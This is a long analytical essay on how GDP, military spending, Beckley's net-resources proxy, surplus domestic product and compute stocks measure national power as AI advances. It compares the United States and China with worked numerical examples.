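The price of AI services has fallen faster than statistical offices are used to. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a fixed level of model performance fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. They describe even the declines of 20 to 30 percent a year in fast-moving fields such as semiconductors as outliers in official statistics.

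Suppose an AI company completes a million tasks in one year at $100 each. The next year, its price falls to $6.25 per task and customers order 24 million tasks of the same quality.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1 million | 24 million |
| Price per task | $100 | $6.25 |
| Revenue | $100 million | $150 million |
| Real output, if statisticians record the full price fall | $100 million | $2.4 billion |
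| Real output, if they record a fall of 25 percent | $100 million | $200 million |

Nominal GDP uses the prices people actually pay, so it records an increase of only 50 percent. Real GDP adjusts for price changes, but only as accurately as its price index measures them. If a cautious index understates the fall in prices, a 24-fold increase in work appears as a doubling.

The choice of index would affect measured growth even for the whole economy. An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its average share of GDP times the natural logarithm of its growth factor. If sales like these, all to final users, rose from 0.3 to 0.45 percent of GDP, the average share would be 0.375 percent. Counting the full price fall, which implies a growth factor of 24, would give 0.00375 × ln 24, or about 1.2 percentage points of GDP growth in a year. The cautious index, with a growth factor of 2, would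 give 0.00375 × ln 2, or about 0.26 points.

The actual figures are more extreme than those in the example. According to Korinek and McKelvey, American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144 percent a year. Quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

The 2,000 percent figure may overstate the economic gain. Korinek and McKelvey hold quality constant by using benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well such scores track economic value. If customers will order the 24-millionth task only at $6.25, it isn't worth more than that to them, and much of the extra output may be drafts nobody reads. This seems a fair defence of GDP for ordinary business, but it is weaker for state power, where a few tasks can matter enormously. For example, a government that finds a flaw in a rival's military network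 gains much more than it paid for the computing time.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue is easier to follow than real output. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 at $105 billion a year, extrapolated from recent months, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The August figure is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, which is roughly $33 trillion.

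The comparison is loose. GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys, and both firms spend heavily on computing, so their contribution to GDP is smaller than their revenue. They also record revenue differently. When a customer reaches their models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI only its own share. On the other hand, the total leaves out Google and the many firms that sell products built on AI. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the entire generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, or about a thousandth of the world economy.

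*Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the American research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. According to a Chinese news report on the study by 张 (Zhang), *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, ByteDance earns about $4 billion from AI, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The total of $11 billion is around 0.05 percent of China's GDP.

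Revenue understates China's AI relative to America's, so these figures don't show that China has only a tenth as much. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, although ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users. Chinese subscriptions are also cheap. Several of the firms publish their models for anyone to run, which lets other companies sell the same service for less. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

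Zhang describes a case from August 2026 that shows how quickly this happens. Zhipu put a new model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and released the model itself on the same day. A day later, 12 competitors were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on the marketplace fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, while total use of the model grew by 17 percent. Anyone judging the model by Zhipu's revenue would have thought it was in decline.

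AI revenue pays for the chips and staff that produce better models in the future. A ten-to-one revenue gap suggests that American developers can finance much more of their own growth than Chinese developers can. But Alibaba and ByteDance can also use income from shopping and advertising, and a government that considers AI a strategic industry can fund it even without customers.

### Nigeria's 89 percent

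In 2014, Nigeria raised its estimate of 2013 GDP by 89 percent, from about 42 trillion naira to 80 trillion, or from roughly $270 billion to $510 billion. Its statisticians had still been giving each industry the weight it had in 1990, when the country had no mobile phone network and hardly any film industry. For the revision, they moved the base year to 2010, added industries and surveyed many more businesses. Telecommunications went from under 1 percent of measured GDP to almost 9 percent. The new figures put Nigeria ahead of South Africa as the largest economy in Africa, though the revision hadn't changed what Nigeria actually produced.

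Nigeria's old GDP figures missed visible activity that people paid for at ordinary prices, and work that AI does for free or inside other firms is even harder to find.

The United States still makes large revisions to its accounts, though it updates them far more often than Nigeria did and, as a rich country with a large statistical office, is unlikely to be wrong by 89 percent. In 2013 American statisticians began to treat research and development as investment instead of a running cost. Together with other revisions made at the time, this raised GDP for 2012 by 3.6 percent, twelve times Furman's estimate for the effect of the data-centre build-out. Korinek and McKelvey suggest treating trained AI models as a separate kind of capital within the same framework. They also propose an "AI GDP" that would put all AI activity in one account beside the ordinary one. They estimate that AI GDP grew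 by more than 2,500 percent in each of 2024 and 2025, while ordinary American GDP grew by between 2 and 3 percent a year.

### Could decisive changes come before growth?

An analyst might accept all these gaps and still expect GDP to provide a warning, assuming that growth would jump before AI changed the balance of power between states.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that GDP might not be a good measure of AI progress. At the time, several prominent forecasters defined AI milestones in terms of economic growth. Ajeya Cotra called AI transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano described a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today,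 so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be hard to miss.

Kokotajlo wants to date the point after which people who hope to steer the course of AI can no longer do much about it. That point could come while growth is still normal, because an ability can change who has power before it changes world output. A developer has a new model before selling it and may use it to build a better one, work that the national accounts record as research spending at cost. A government could use the model to break codes or influence an election without selling anything. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 fit this pattern, since their researchers found them with models that had no customers yet.

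History offers some support. In another 2020 essay, Kokotajlo discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires after starting with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. World output grew by a fraction of a percent a year in the sixteenth century, and nobody in Mexico could have predicted the conquest from Spain's growth figures in 1518. The analogy is imperfect because smallpox killed a large part of the population and Cortés had many thousands of local allies, but a measure of Spanish production would have missed those factors too.

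One objection to using world output is that growth would speed up first in the leading country. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced country is a better measure but thought that most of the argument still held. That seems right, since the delay between having an ability and selling it exists in the leading country too.

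The more serious objection is that measured output would probably rise before any AI system could overturn the balance of power. Several companies will probably have slightly worse systems first. These would still be very valuable to banks, drug companies and software firms, and competition would push developers to sell them. Christiano gives a similar reason for expecting a slow takeoff.

Events since 2020 have partly supported this view. AI revenue has grown at a pace that almost no industry has matched, which gave anyone following these companies warning well before any state gained a decisive advantage. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year for six years, it would multiply by 729, taking a market of $200 billion to about $146 trillion, more than the world economy produces today. They call this calculation very naive and use it only to show that either revenue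 growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

But the warning came from company revenue, while GDP growth stayed ordinary. Economists have a standard explanation for why it might stay ordinary for much longer: the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold back the total. Suppose a new medicine takes 100 weeks, of which 20 go on research at a computer and 80 on trials with patients. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes two weeks and the medicine takes 82. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the whole job gets faster by

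1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.2 and k = 10, this is about 1.22. Even if the research took no time, the result could not exceed 1.25. Soto and colleagues make the same point about firms, where a bottleneck later in the process can cancel a 10 percent gain on one task. Governments can also create bottlenecks. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that regulation will keep AI from transforming housing or medicine, so strong systems could exist without making everybody rich.

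The slow sectors, which some take as a reason to expect less from AI, limit some kinds of national power but not others. A state that needs ships has to wait for shipyards, and better software shortens that wait only a little. But housing and hospitals, which make up a large part of GDP and help to keep its growth low, don't delay a state that wants to read a rival's messages.

On balance, Kokotajlo's claim that decisive changes could precede faster growth looks correct. Whether this happens depends largely on how long developers keep their best AI systems to themselves. As long as developers sell these systems within months of building them, their revenue should give some warning. If a government or laboratory kept a much better system for its own use, neither revenue nor GDP would give that warning.

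### What military budgets call AI

Military spending measures how much a state pays for its forces, not what those forces can do. It still seems a closer measure of power than GDP, since governments spend the money to prevail over other governments.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, was the first to list autonomy as a separate category. The category totalled $13.4 billion, about 1.4 percent of the roughly $962 billion requested. It included $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, some of which people fly by remote control. About $1.2 billion was for software to connect different kinds of systems, and only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself. AI made up between 0.02 and 1.4 percent of the request, depending on what counts as AI. Ordinary programmes for satellites, logistics and intelligence also contain unlabelled AI, and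 parts of the intelligence budget are secret.

China publishes much less. Its announced military budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, about $247 billion, with no figure for AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used thousands of Chinese military purchasing records to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The estimate covered only contracts that the military chose to publish, and they dated from 2020, before the current kind of AI existed.

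Even perfect data on military budgets would leave out most of the spending that pays for military AI. American companies are spending $840 billion a year on data centres and equipment, nearly as much as the Pentagon's entire budget request. This spending is meant to serve businesses and consumers, but the armed forces can rent the resulting models for very little. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, which would buy perhaps eight or nine F-35 fighters. Nuclear submarines have no civilian customers to share the cost, so armed forces cannot get a similar bargain on them.

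### More capability for less money

AI can raise a state's military capability while its spending falls. Suppose an army pays $100 million a year for AI that searches satellite images. At the rate of decline that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the same work costs $6 million a year later. If the army then searches five times as many images, it pays $30 million, and its military spending drops by $70 million.

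Military spending can also understate the power of cheap weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. The drones cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and Ukraine had trained software to help steer some of them when they lost their signal. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed around ten aircraft and damaged others, including bombers that Russia no longer builds. The drones would add very little to Ukraine's military spending, and Russia's spending would not reflect the loss until it paid for replacements.

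Defence against such weapons can make military spending an even more misleading measure of strength. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and an Iranian-designed Shahed drone about $40,000. A state that fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about a hundred times as much as its attacker, and so ranks as the stronger of the two when strength is measured by military expenditure.

Still, total military spending rarely falls because one item gets cheaper. Armies usually spend the savings on something else, and Ukraine uses expensive air defences and artillery alongside its drones. A state with a large budget can also copy a cheap innovation quickly once it notices it. High spending is still decent evidence that a state could fight a long war, but poor evidence about which of two large spenders uses AI better. A sudden change in either budget will usually have causes other than AI. In January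 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, and the increase alone would be about forty times the autonomy request for 2026.

### Exchange rates and secrecy

To compare military budgets, analysts have to convert them into one currency. At the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, China's 2025 budget comes to $247 billion. But a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in the United States, especially when it pays for personnel. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both countries. At a parity rate of around 3.5 yuan to the dollar, the same budget comes to more than $500 billion.

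Neither the market exchange rate nor purchasing power parity converts Chinese AI spending accurately. Chinese soldiers and engineers earn less than American ones, so the market rate understates how many of them the budget can employ. Advanced chips sell at world prices, so purchasing power parity overstates how much computing the budget can buy. Just as worse chips raise energy use without adding capability, export controls can raise spending without adding capability, because a Chinese buyer who pays a smuggler's premium or needs more chips spends more for the same result.

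Analysts also disagree about which spending to convert. China's official figure for 2024, about $231 billion, leaves out some research, the paramilitary police and other items that many analysts count as military. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion, and the Pentagon estimated between $330 billion and $450 billion. The $120 billion gap between the Pentagon's low and high estimates is nine times the entire American budget request for autonomous systems, so China could double or halve its spending on military AI and its total would still fall within the Pentagon's range.

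## Gross and net resources

CINC, GDP and military spending count what a country produces or fields without deducting the costs of producing it, feeding the population and keeping order. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that this makes them misleading measures of power, because a state can use against its rivals only its net resources, meaning what is left after those costs.

Measuring net rather than gross resources seems to favour a country with a lead in AI. AI systems do work without needing food or pensions or causing unrest, so a country whose extra workers are software should have more left over than one whose extra workers are people. But a net measure will show this only if it captures both the work and the costs.

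### Production, welfare and security costs

Production costs include the raw materials a country uses up and the damage it does while making things. GDP excludes intermediate inputs such as raw materials, but it doesn't deduct for worn-out machines, emptied mines or polluted rivers. If a chemical plant poisons a river and the government pays a contractor to clean it, GDP includes both the chemicals and the cleaning.

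Welfare costs are what a country spends on food, basic health care, schooling, pensions and other things that keep its people alive and able to work. Security costs cover police, prisons, border guards and the troops who have to stay at home. GDP counts all of this spending as output.

CINC even counts some burdens as strengths. Every extra inhabitant raises a country's score, including farmers who eat everything they grow. An army of 300,000 needed to control a rebellious province counts as much as one the same size that could be sent abroad.

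Gross measures therefore overstate the power of poor countries with many people. A billion subsistence farmers produce a great deal in total, but they consume nearly all of it, leaving the government little to spend on ships. Beckley's main modern example is China. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of the book in which he developed the argument, quotes his description of an economy burdened by "feeding, policing, protecting, and cleaning up after one-fifth of humanity".

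Ideally, an analyst would draw up a balance sheet of assets and liabilities for every country. The World Bank and the United Nations have tried something similar for national wealth, but their estimates go back only a few decades, and nobody has such accounts for the nineteenth century. The estimates also sometimes conflict. Emma Ashford, one of the reviewers, notes that the two organizations reach opposite conclusions about China's natural resources.

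### Output squared divided by population

For long comparisons Beckley uses a shortcut, which he takes from a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch: multiply a country's GDP by its GDP per person. GDP stands for the size of a country's resources and GDP per person for how efficiently it uses them. If Y is output and P is population,

net resources ≈ Y × (Y / P) = Y² / P

If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, but one has a billion people and the other has 250 million, their GDP is equal but the less populous country's net score is four times as high. Net scores and GDP give different comparisons only when income per person differs. If a country doubles both its population and its output, for example, its net score doubles, as its GDP does.

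Output enters the calculation twice, so any error in measuring it does too. This matters a great deal when comparing the United States and China, because China's GDP can roughly double depending on the exchange rate used. The table assumes populations of 340 million and 1.4 billion and uses round figures for output.

| | Market exchange rate | Purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| American GDP | $33 trillion | $33 trillion |
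| Chinese GDP | $20 trillion | $41 trillion |
| American GDP divided by Chinese GDP | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| The same ratio for GDP per person | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| The same ratio for net resources | 11.2 | 2.7 |

The United States leads on the net measure at either rate, but a lead of 11 to one would justify very different policies from a lead of 2.7 to one. In *The Topography of Geopolitics*, Shaw, a New Zealand army officer, used the Maddison Project's historical GDP data and found an American lead of 4.7 to one in 2013, 4 to one in 2015 and 4.2 to one in 2018. Shaw then applied the formula to the OECD's long-term growth forecasts, which are more favorable to China. Under those forecasts, China's net resources rise to about 80 percent of America's by around 2040 and then stay near that level.

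### Britain, China and the Soviet Union

Gross and net measures usually agree on who is stronger, so most wars can't show which measure is better. Beckley looked at long rivalries between great powers in which the two disagreed sharply, and checked which one matched what happened. He compared balances of resources, meaning one state's share of the two rivals' combined resources. The gross and net balances differ by 33 percentage points for Britain and China in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and by 26 for the United States and the Soviet Union.

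The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China had about 358 million people and an output of $190 billion in 1990 dollars, while Britain had 31 million people and an output of $100 billion. Britain thus had about 34 percent of the two countries' combined GDP but about 76 percent of their combined net resources.

Events matched the balance of net resources. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, Britain sent no more than about 20,000 troops against an empire with some 800,000 soldiers on its rolls, most of them scattered across the country in garrisons. China lost, gave up Hong Kong and paid an indemnity in silver. From 1850 to 1864 it fought the Taiping Rebellion, in which at least 20 million people died. The rebellion imposed enormous security costs that measures of China's GDP and army size did not reflect.

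One weakness of this case is that Britain also had better guns and iron steamships that could sail up Chinese rivers against the wind. Rich countries in that period had both lower costs relative to output and better technology, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. This matters because income and technology don't always rise together. China now builds AI models that trail the American ones by months, although its GDP per person is between a seventh and a third of America's.

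The Soviet case fits the theory less well. Joshua Shifrinson notes in the H-Diplo/ISSF reviews that Soviet GDP never exceeded 40 percent of American GDP, yet American leaders treated the Soviet Union as a serious threat for more than four decades. With 40 percent of American output and a population about a fifth larger, the Soviet Union would have had only 12 percent of the two countries' combined net resources. Shaw finds the same pattern with Japan, which fought the United States for almost four years in the Second World War despite having far fewer net resources.

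Mobilisation explains much of this. Suppose the Soviet Union spent 15 percent of its output on its armed forces and the United States 6 percent, which is roughly what many estimates suggest for parts of the Cold War. With 40 percent of American output, the Soviet Union would have matched American military spending. It couldn't sustain this indefinitely and eventually collapsed, as a net measure would lead one to expect. But an American official in 1975 needed to know how dangerous the Soviet Union was that year, and the net balance would have greatly understated the danger.

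### Wars, disputes and earlier studies

Beckley also tested the proxy on wars and militarized disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries. He predicted that the side with more resources would win each contest, then counted how often the prediction was right. The net measure was right 8 to 10 percentage points more often than gross measures in wars and 6 points more often in disputes.

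That improvement is real but modest. Great powers have fought few wars, and in a sample of 50 wars, a difference of 8 to 10 points would come from only four or five. The same few countries also appear repeatedly, so the cases aren't independent. If the formula is right about Britain and China once, it will tend to be right every time they fight.

Beckley also replicated recent studies from leading journals that had used a gross measure of power. He replaced that measure with GDP multiplied by GDP per person and kept the rest of each statistical model the same. The new model fitted the data better in most cases.

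This was in-sample fit, meaning how closely a model reproduces the data used to estimate it. A model can do well on that test by picking up chance patterns in the data. That risk is smaller than usual here, because swapping one variable for another doesn't make the model more flexible. Carroll and Kenkel also tested their alternative to CINC on data the models hadn't used.

Together, the tests are good evidence that GDP and GDP per person predict who wins better than GDP alone. They don't show that this is because GDP per person captures costs. Rich countries also have better-educated soldiers, more capable officials and newer equipment, any of which could produce the same results.

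### Why growth from AI counts twice

Suppose AI raises a country's output by 20 percent and its population stays the same. GDP rises by a factor of 1.2. The net measure becomes

(1.2Y)² / P = 1.44 × Y² / P

so it rises by 44 percent. If the country had instead gained the 20 percent by admitting 20 percent more people of average productivity, P would have grown too, and the net score would have risen by only a factor of 1.2. The formula thus gives AI workers a bonus over human ones, which fits the idea that software has no mouths to feed.

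Growth like this could change Shaw's projected ranking. If AI raised American output 20 percent above the forecast for 2040 without raising Chinese output, China would have about 56 percent of America's net resources instead of 80 percent.

For now the effect is tiny. Furman estimates that the data-centre boom has added 0.3 to 0.6 percent to American GDP, which raises the net measure by only 0.6 to 1.2 percent. That would turn a lead of 4.2 to one into at most 4.25 to one.

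The bonus also depends on statisticians recording the growth. If AI adds 20 percent to output but the accounts capture only half of that gain, measured GDP rises by 10 percent and the net measure by 21 percent instead of 44. National accounts probably miss a good deal of what AI produces, and squaring GDP makes the shortfall larger.

AI that adds capability without adding measured output, such as better codebreaking on an unchanged budget, changes neither number, because Y and P stay the same. Beckley's formula corrects the treatment of costs, but it measures benefits through GDP, so it misses any benefit that GDP misses.

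### What it costs to keep an AI worker

The formula deducts costs only through population. AI systems aren't part of the population, so the formula wrongly treats their upkeep as zero.

Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build, of which $30 billion goes on chips, servers and networking equipment that last five years, and $10 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. Suppose also that it runs at 80 percent of capacity, which uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour.

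| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Replacing chips, servers and networking | $6.0 billion |
| Replacing buildings and power equipment | $0.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $7.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the chips cost twelve times as much as the electricity, although electricity gets most of the public attention. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the total would rise to $11 billion. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years, and some investors consider that too long. The chips seldom fail that quickly and lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work with less power, so a state in an emergency could run old chips for years after their accounting life ended.

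At the Abilene site's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt supports about 500,000 advanced chips, so each costs around $14,000 a year to keep. That is about as much as 13 people consume at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. Americans, however, each consume more than $60,000 worth of goods and services a year on average. AI labour is therefore much cheaper than human labour if one chip does the work of one American, but much more expensive if it does the work of one very poor farmer.

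No one knows how many workers a chip can replace. The number varies with the job and the model, and it is rising fast. If AI prices keep falling at the rate that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, upkeep per unit of work will fall sharply even if upkeep per chip hardly changes.

GDP handles some of these costs correctly. It already excludes a data centre's electricity, which is an intermediate input. But it doesn't deduct depreciation, the value that equipment such as chips loses each year. Net domestic product, a less widely used figure, does.

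The difference between gross and net resources is large enough to matter. If Americans keep spending $840 billion a year on data centres, and three-quarters of that continues to go on equipment that lasts five years, then after five years they will need $630 billion a year just to replace what has worn out or become obsolete. If AI adds 20 percent, or $6.6 trillion, to American output, deducting the $630 billion reduces the gain to about 18 percent, and the net measure rises by a factor of 1.39, compared with 1.44 without the deduction. If AI adds only 1 percent, or $330 billion, the equipment costs more than it brings in, but the uncorrected formula would still show a gain of 2 percent.

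### Displaced workers and the cost of policing

Most of the money that supports people who lose their jobs to AI isn't a new cost to the country. Suppose AI takes over a translator's job and does the same amount of translation. Total output hasn't fallen, and the country has to feed the translator just as it did before. But the translator, who used to live on wages, now lives on a benefit that the government funds from taxes.

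This shift still matters for state power because it uses up the government's capacity to tax. If five million Americans lost their jobs and each received $30,000 a year, the programme would cost $150 billion. That is less than half a percent of GDP but almost a sixth of the Pentagon's budget request for 2026. Retraining and administration would add new costs. If the displaced workers found other jobs, output would rise and much of the problem would go away.

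AI could also change the cost of keeping order, which may help China more than the United States. In the 2010s, China's published spending on internal security exceeded its published military budget. Software that recognises faces, transcribes calls and flags suspicious messages does work that once took many police officers and informers. Suppose a government spends $200 billion a year on internal security and AI lets it do the same job for a quarter less. It would save $50 billion, about a fifth of China's announced military budget for 2025.

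None of this would appear as a gain in Y²/P. If the government moved the $50 billion from police wages to missiles, GDP would stay the same. If it dismissed the officers and they found no other work, GDP would fall by $50 billion, because GDP includes government work at cost. In a $20 trillion economy, Y²/P would then fall by half a percent, even though the state would have more money to use against its rivals.

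The saving isn't guaranteed. Criminals and foreign agencies can use AI too, and a country may have to spend more on protecting its banks, hospitals and power grid. People who have lost their jobs may also protest. A balance sheet for AI would have to estimate each of these items separately.

| Item | Effect on what a state has left to use | Effect on Y²/P |
|---|---|---|
| AI services that final users buy | Gain | Rises, with the gain counted twice |
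| AI work inside an intelligence agency | Gain | None if the budget is unchanged |
| Electricity for data centres | Cost | Already deducted from the output of AI services |
| Wear on chips | Cost | None |
| Benefits for displaced workers | Mostly a transfer, but a burden on the budget | None |
| Cheaper policing | Gain | None, or a fall if former officers stay idle |

### Oil states and poor provinces

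Beckley calls the formula a "primitive proxy", and it produces some odd rankings. Qatar has about three million people and a GDP of roughly $220 billion. Pakistan has 250 million people and about $400 billion. At market exchange rates, the formula gives Qatar some 25 times Pakistan's net resources, although Pakistan has nuclear weapons and more than 600,000 active troops.

Oil and gas explain much of this. GDP counts the sale of a barrel as income without deducting the loss of the oil, which is the kind of production cost that net resources should exclude. Instead of deducting that cost, the formula squares the income. Ashford finds a related inconsistency in Beckley's book, which lists America's natural resources as an asset but criticises Russia's economy for depending on oil and gas.

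Data centres could create new cases like Qatar. If a country of its size exported an extra $50 billion of AI services a year, its net score would rise by half. But it would depend on foreign companies for the chips and probably the models, and it could lose access to either.

Under the formula, many poor people also lower a country's score, even when they produce more than they consume. For small changes, the percentage change in Y²/P is twice the percentage change in output minus the percentage change in population. Any group whose income per person is below half the national average therefore lowers the score.

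Suppose a country's interior has 60 percent of the people and 30 percent of the output. If the interior vanished, the country's score would be multiplied by 0.7² / 0.4, or about 1.22. By this measure, the country would be more powerful after losing almost a third of its economy. That seems wrong for most purposes, and especially for AI. The poverty of farmers a thousand miles away doesn't make an engineer in Hangzhou less able to train a model. Low wages can even help, since they make it cheaper to employ soldiers, shipbuilders and the people who build power lines.

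### Why multiply by income only once?

Nothing in the argument about costs says how heavily GDP per person should count. One can write a whole family of measures as

Y × (Y / P)^k

This is ordinary GDP when k = 0 and Beckley's proxy when k = 1. With the purchasing power parity figures above, the choice of k determines which country is ahead.

| k | American score divided by Chinese score | Effect of a 20 percent rise in output |
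|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | × 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | × 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.7 | × 1.44 |
| 2 | 8.8 | × 1.73 |

The two countries score equally when k is about 0.18. The factor of 1.44 for AI growth therefore depends as much on the choice of exponent as on any fact about AI. Choosing k = 1 is defensible because it is the simplest option after zero and did well in the tests on wars and disputes. A more complex formula with adjustable weights would give its designer more room to obtain the ranking they expected.

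Ashford's objection seems harder to answer. Beckley's argument is about investment, skills and security costs, but the proxy includes none of them directly. Two countries with the same output and population get the same score, even if one lies between two oceans and the other has hostile neighbours and a civil war. Ashford also says that when Beckley does add up security costs in the book's case studies, he leaves out the National Guard and an American fund for war spending but includes China's domestic security.

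A state may also never turn some of its wealth into military force. For decades Japan, one of the richest countries in the world, kept its military spending close to 1 percent of GDP. A net measure describes what a government could use if it chose to and had time to mobilise. It does not show whether the government will do so, or whether the companies that own most of a country's AI would cooperate.

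Mauro Gilli, another of the H-Diplo/ISSF reviewers, raised a concern that has become more relevant since. A technological revolution might "make current sources of wealth and power obsolete", and much would then depend on whose institutions suit the new technology. Beckley's tests cover two centuries in which rich countries also had the best machines, so they can't show whether income per person will remain a good indicator of power if a middle-income country can get AI almost as good as the leader's.

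### Subtracting the cost of survival

Multiplying by GDP per person isn't the only way to get from gross to net. Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, do what the word "net" suggests and subtract. They divide GDP into subsistence income, the "bread" that people need to survive, and surplus income, which a state could spend on either guns or butter. They call the surplus Surplus Domestic Product, or SDP. Our World in Data reproduces the formula in its notes on a military spending dataset:

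SDP = GDP − 365 × τ × P

Here τ is the cost of keeping one person alive for a day, usually $3. If subsistence would cost more than GDP, SDP is zero.

A hypothetical country of 100 million people has a GDP of $150 billion, or $1,500 per person. Subsistence costs $109.5 billion, which leaves a surplus domestic product (SDP) of $40.5 billion. If the country spends $3 billion on its armed forces, that is 2 percent of its GDP but 7.4 percent of its SDP. Military spending as a share of GDP therefore greatly understates the burden on poor states.

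Anders and colleagues used SDP to test a prediction from international relations theory that states decide how much to arm in response to the distribution of power. The evidence was mixed when they measured power by GDP, but it strongly supported the theory when they used SDP. This finding suggests that governments respond to something closer to surplus than to gross output. But Beckley's tests are mainly about who wins, and a measure that explains how much states arm may not be the best guide to how well they fight.

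SDP ranks China ahead of the United States, while Beckley's proxy ranks the United States ahead. At $3 a day, subsistence costs about $0.37 trillion for Americans and $1.53 trillion for the Chinese. Subtracting these amounts from GDP at purchasing power parity leaves $32.6 trillion and $39.5 trillion, so the American surplus is 83 percent of the Chinese one. Without the subtraction, American GDP is 80 percent of Chinese GDP. Subtracting $3 a day per person hardly changes the total for a country well above subsistence, but its score under Beckley's formula is still lower for every dollar by which its income per person trails the leader's.

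The measures also treat AI growth differently. The table shows what happens to each when AI raises output by 20 percent.

| Measure | United States | Country with $1,500 per person |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | × 1.20 | × 1.20 |
| GDP × GDP per person | × 1.44 | × 1.44 |
| SDP | × 1.20 | × 1.74 |

Measured by SDP, the poor country gains the most in proportion, because its existing output already covers its people's survival and the whole increase is surplus. This is probably right, since a poor country that could use cheap AI to improve its farms and tax offices would have money to spend that it never had before. But the American gain is still about 220 times as large in absolute terms.

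SDP also depends on an arbitrary number, the threshold τ. With Maddison's figures for 1870, a threshold of $1 a day gives Britain 60 percent of the two countries' combined surplus when it is compared with China. At $2 a day China has no surplus, although its government was paying hundreds of thousands of soldiers at the time. States have often taken resources from people who had almost nothing.

Bare survival may also be the wrong threshold for a rich country. In work on war economies summarised by Mises Wire, the political economist Klaus Knorr counted as "disposable surplus" only what remains above the standard of living that most people will accept politically. Suppose Americans would accept no less than $40,000 each and Chinese no less than $12,000, about 41 percent of average income in each country. The surpluses would be $19.4 trillion and $24.2 trillion, a ratio of 0.80, the same as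 for GDP. If the minimum people accept rises in proportion to their income, subtracting it doesn't change the ratio.

People's expectations could therefore determine how much of the growth from AI a government can use. If AI raised American output by 20 percent and people accepted their old minimum of $40,000, the surplus would grow by a third. If their minimum also rose by 20 percent, the surplus would grow by only a fifth. Wars have made people accept less, but a government can't count on that in a dispute over something most voters have never heard of.

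Subtraction has one practical advantage for AI: an analyst can deduct further costs in dollars, most obviously the upkeep of the machines. Replacing $630 billion of American data-centre equipment a year would cost more than keeping all 340 million Americans alive at $3 a day. To make the same deduction for China or the Gulf states, an analyst would need to know how many chips each holds, how old they are and what replacements would cost, and the national accounts list none of these.

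## Compute stocks as a measure of power

National accounts don't list AI chips, but several research groups now count them from company reports, customs records and satellite images. They add up the speed of a country's chips in a common unit to get its compute stock, which is probably the most promising measure of national power designed around AI.

### Why count chips

Compute limits how many copies of a model can run at once. It also limits how good the model can become, because developers need chips to train it. Training ends after some months, but each copy uses chips for as long as it runs.

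Chips are easier to count than AI's other ingredients because a chip can only be in one place at a time, whereas data sets can be copied and engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Few companies can make the best chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: the silicon wafers that carry the circuits, the packaging that joins those circuits to memory, and the fast memory itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the wafers and does the packaging for the leading chip designers. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so more money can't quickly increase the supply. By May 2026, chip supply had become a binding constraint on new data centres, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

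Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. One reason they give is that an early lead compounds. A developer that gets its chips running sooner trains better models, attracts more customers and has better tools for building the next generation. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life. Large projects take about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 in Germany.

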